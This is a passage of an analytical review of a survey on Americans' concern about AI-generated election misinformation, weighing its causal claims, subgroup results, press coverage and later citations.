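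The argument is convincing about election results, but the survey asked only about what AI "could" be used for. A person could reasonably have been concerned about that in 2023 while expecting few fakes and no effect on the result, and the robocall five months later was the kind of use the question described. Low counts in 2024 are evidence against the more dramatic predictions, such as the "tech-enabled Armageddon" that Simon and Altay quote, but being "somewhat concerned" is a much milder view.

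The warnings may have helped keep the numbers down. Simon and Altay accept that the concern may have done some good, and that overreacting to AI's risks may be less harmful in the long run than underreacting. They also say that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

Counts of fakes would miss any harm done when bad actors dismiss real evidence as a deepfake. The law professor Nathaniel Persily says this is the bigger worry in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Simon and Altay agree that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to it, because politicians have always found ways to deny inconvenient facts.

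The other reply to Simon and Altay is that 2024 may have been too early to judge. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that generative AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared, but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that such ads were spreading by 2026, and that 85% of Americans in a Marist survey that March thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. Persuasion may also be less of an obstacle than Simon and Altay suggest. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University experiment in which deepfake videos about a fictional ballot initiative influenced the 632 participants as much as real media did. But the researchers showed participants the videos directly,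 so the experiment did not test whether deepfakes can get people's attention in the first place.

Political consultants are also rapidly adopting AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants' survey of 213 of its members. Much of this use may be harmless, since Simon and Altay cite an earlier survey in which consultants mostly used AI for routine administration. The Scripps poll can't show whether deception has increased, because it relies on voters to know when an ad has fooled them. Repeating the 2024 counts for the midterms would better test whether fakes have become more common.

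## How the finding has been reported and used

Yan and colleagues advise journalists to consider more balanced reporting, AI literacy campaigns to focus on "building knowledge rather than fostering fear", and the public to try generative AI tools. The advice may be good, but it doesn't all follow from the survey, because some of it is older than the finding. Wihbey and Morrow's AI Literacy Lab was already working on training for journalists in October 2023, when it first published the 83% figure, ten months before the analysis linking concern to news came out.

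### Balanced reporting

The argument for balance depends on the assumptions that coverage of AI was lopsided and that this made people worry, but the survey tested neither. The *Survey questions appendix* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) contains no question about the tone of the news people followed. The authors aim their advice especially at science and technology journalists, but they didn't ask what kind of programme viewers had watched, and a report on a fake campaign ad could easily come from a political correspondent.

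The wider survey asked whether media reports about AI made people optimistic about the future. According to the AI Literacy Lab, 54.6% of people with a STEM background said yes, compared with 26.2% of everyone else, which works out to about 29% overall. The question measures people's reactions, and people who aren't optimistic aren't necessarily alarmed. Comparing television viewers' answers with non-viewers' would be a simple first test of whether television left people gloomier, but neither the lab's report nor the article makes that comparison.

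Balance is also a doubtful aim for some stories. Yan and colleagues want "a fair depiction of both potential benefits and risks", which suits a feature about AI in general. But when a cloned voice tells people not to vote, there is no obvious benefit to report alongside the risk, and viewers mainly need to know what happened and how many people got the call.

### Knowledge as a cure for worry

In its October 2023 report, the lab suggested that more technical knowledge "could diminish anxiety", because people with a STEM background were more positive about AI. They were more optimistic about media reports, more likely to say they understood AI's benefits (90.7% against 74.3%), and more likely to believe that AI won't wipe out humanity (50.5% against 37.5%).

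On the election question, however, people with a STEM background were no less concerned than everyone else. Their odds ratio was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 3.35). If 83% of people without a STEM background were concerned, that would mean about 89% of people with one were, with a range of 81% to 94% across the interval. The group had only about 97 members, so the survey can't show that they worried more, but it makes it unlikely that they worried much less.

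The two results are compatible, because people can like a technology and still fear one use of it. In the same survey, 62% said it would be good for society to use AI to find false information on social media. Since 83% were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, at least 45% held both views.

Using both results to argue for more education is harder to accept. The lab took the optimism of people with a STEM background as a sign that education could calm the public. Yan and colleagues take the same group's concern as a reason for more education, suggesting that its members may not be keeping up with AI. If education is recommended whether technically trained people worry less than everyone else or just as much, comparing the two groups doesn't test whether education works. A STEM background is also a poor measure of knowledge about AI, since it includes fields such as geology.

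The lower concern among people who could name the latest version of ChatGPT is more encouraging, though it could be chance. But a version number is trivia, and knowing it may mostly identify people who already like AI. A trial of a literacy course would be much better evidence. The trial should also test whether people learn to judge the risks more accurately, since a course that only made them calmer could do harm if the risks were real. Yan and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the concerns were warranted.

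### Trying the tools

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that using AI tools was not associated with lower concern, but they still recommend trying the tools, arguing that this would help to "demystify" them.

Another survey gives this advice some support. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, using a commercial panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into one scale. After adjusting for gender, education, trust in science and several other factors, they found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than people who had not (p = .001).

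That figure is probably the gap between users and non-users, although the questionnaire recorded use in five steps from "never" to "daily". If the coefficients in the same table were changes per step, daily users would score 3.4 points higher than non-users on support for developing AI, which was measured on a scale from 1 to 7. A gap that large is hard to believe, while one of 0.26 points is small but plausible.

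Only one of the eight outcomes was about elections, and the others included robots becoming conscious and robots caring for the elderly. Using ChatGPT might make people think a conscious robot is less likely without making them less worried about fake audio of a candidate. Palm and colleagues don't report how tool use relates to the election item alone.

Their regression also leaves out age, although they recorded it. They cite earlier surveys in which younger people used the tools more and trusted AI more, so age could explain part of the gap. People who already like AI are also more likely to try it.

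The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other. Users may be slightly more relaxed than non-users about AI in general but just as worried about election fakes. Neither survey can show whether persuading reluctant people to use ChatGPT would change their minds. An experiment could test this by giving some people the tools for a few weeks and comparing them with people who weren't given them.

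### From preprint to article

Iyer covered the preprint for Tech Policy Press, a news and opinion site, on 19 September 2024, before peer review was complete. Yan and colleagues had submitted the manuscript to the journal five weeks earlier.

Iyer describes the 1,000 respondents as a random sample, but Dynata used quotas. Iyer also writes that news consumption, especially television, had the most impact on "amplifying fears", a causal claim that this survey can't support. Iyer compares television viewers with people "who relied on other sources", but the comparison group was everyone who hadn't ticked television. Respondents could tick several sources, so many of the viewers may have used other sources too.

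The preprint's phrase "mean AI syndrome" encouraged some of the causal readings of the finding. In the published article, Yan and colleagues are more careful, and even play down "television's direct influence" when they discuss older viewers. But they still ask in their research questions what might "contribute" to concern, and they use the same verb in the heading about "rising concerns". A reader who skims the article could easily conclude that news consumption causes the concern.

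The advice on education also became milder. Iyer quotes the authors as wanting to "reform the education system" to include more up-to-date material on generative AI, but in the article they ask only for literacy campaigns to include it.

Iyer's account and the article also differ on the direction of the tool-use result. Iyer describes people familiar with the tools as marginally less likely to be concerned, while the article describes people with more experience as slightly more concerned. Neither difference was statistically significant, and such a reversal would be expected if tool use and concern had little or no association.

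### What later works take the study to show

By May 2026, the journal's page for the article by Yan and colleagues showed 12,829 views and 10 citations in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. Those counts don't show how readers interpreted the article, and the uses described here are too few to show which interpretation is most common.

The study is safest to cite as evidence that many Americans were worried. The Social Science Research Council lists the article by Yan and colleagues in an online research library and reproduces the abstract, including its "four out of five" figure. The data support this use, though the figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned". Other surveys also found widespread concern. Palm and colleagues found that fake photos and audio in an election worried people more than any of the other seven outcomes, narrowly ahead of AI scams. On that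 item, 57% were very or extremely concerned, and only 9% were "not at all" or "a little bit" concerned. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84% were concerned about people using AI to create fake content.

Simon and Altay also cite the survey in an argument about the media. They suggest that people's belief that AI has large effects on elections, which they call "partially co-created by media coverage", could reduce trust in democracy and make voters less willing to accept results. They correctly describe higher news consumption as "linked to" concern, which is more careful than Iyer's wording. But the survey gives their argument only limited support, because worried people may have sought out the news. Being concerned about what AI "could" do is also different from believing that AI had changed a result, and the published questions don't cover trust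 in elections. Simon and Altay themselves expect any such effect on trust to be small compared with the structural causes of its long decline.

The study's data don't show that the worry was unfounded, though its references to "sensationalized news coverage" and to fostering fear invite that reading. Finding out where a worry came from doesn't settle whether it is justified. People who follow hurricane forecasts are probably more worried about hurricanes than people who don't, but the forecasts may still be accurate. When Simon and Altay argue that people exaggerated the danger, they rely on counts of AI fakes and research on persuasion, which are the right kinds of evidence for that claim.

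In the introduction to their paper on misleading posts on X, Drolsbach and Pröllochs cite the study among research warning that AI-generated misinformation can seriously harm society, for example by reducing trust in the media and democracy. Yan and colleagues discuss such dangers as background, including the New Hampshire robocall, but their survey measured how many people were worried. They didn't test whether AI misinformation had harmed anyone's trust. Drolsbach and Pröllochs make a similar point later in their paper, citing four of the same works but not this one, and their argument doesn't depend on the study.

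### The proposed follow-up

Wihbey told Iyer that the team might repeat the survey after the election and compare the results. Wihbey called the existing coverage of the "Anglo-American sphere" parochial and wanted to include continental Europe, Africa, Latin America and Asia, but said cost was always an issue. In the article, Yan and colleagues call their data a baseline for tracking opinion through the election. They recommend comparing countries and using digital records of what people watch and read.

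The survey could not be repeated exactly after November 2024, because its main question was about that year's campaign. The researchers would have to ask about a later election or ask people to look back. Either change would make it harder to tell whether different answers came from a shift in opinion or from the new wording. Interviewing the original respondents again would at least show whether those who had followed more AI news in 2023 later became more worried.

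A smaller comparison between countries may already be possible, because Dynata also ran the August 2023 study in the United Kingdom and Canada. The article presents only the American results.

*Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study by other researchers, compares countries using 90 interviews conducted in 2024 with 45 active users of digital news in Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. The interviews explored what participants meant by "misinformation", which the 2023 survey had left undefined, and their ideas of it were often broad. Because the 45 participants were chosen for their interest in digital news, the study can't estimate how common concern was in any of the three countries, so it can't replace the survey Wihbey had in mind.

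HKS Misinformation Review, which published the first survey, does not appear to have published a follow-up. In July 2026, its *Articles By Garrett Morrow* page still listed only the original article, though the team could have published a second survey elsewhere.
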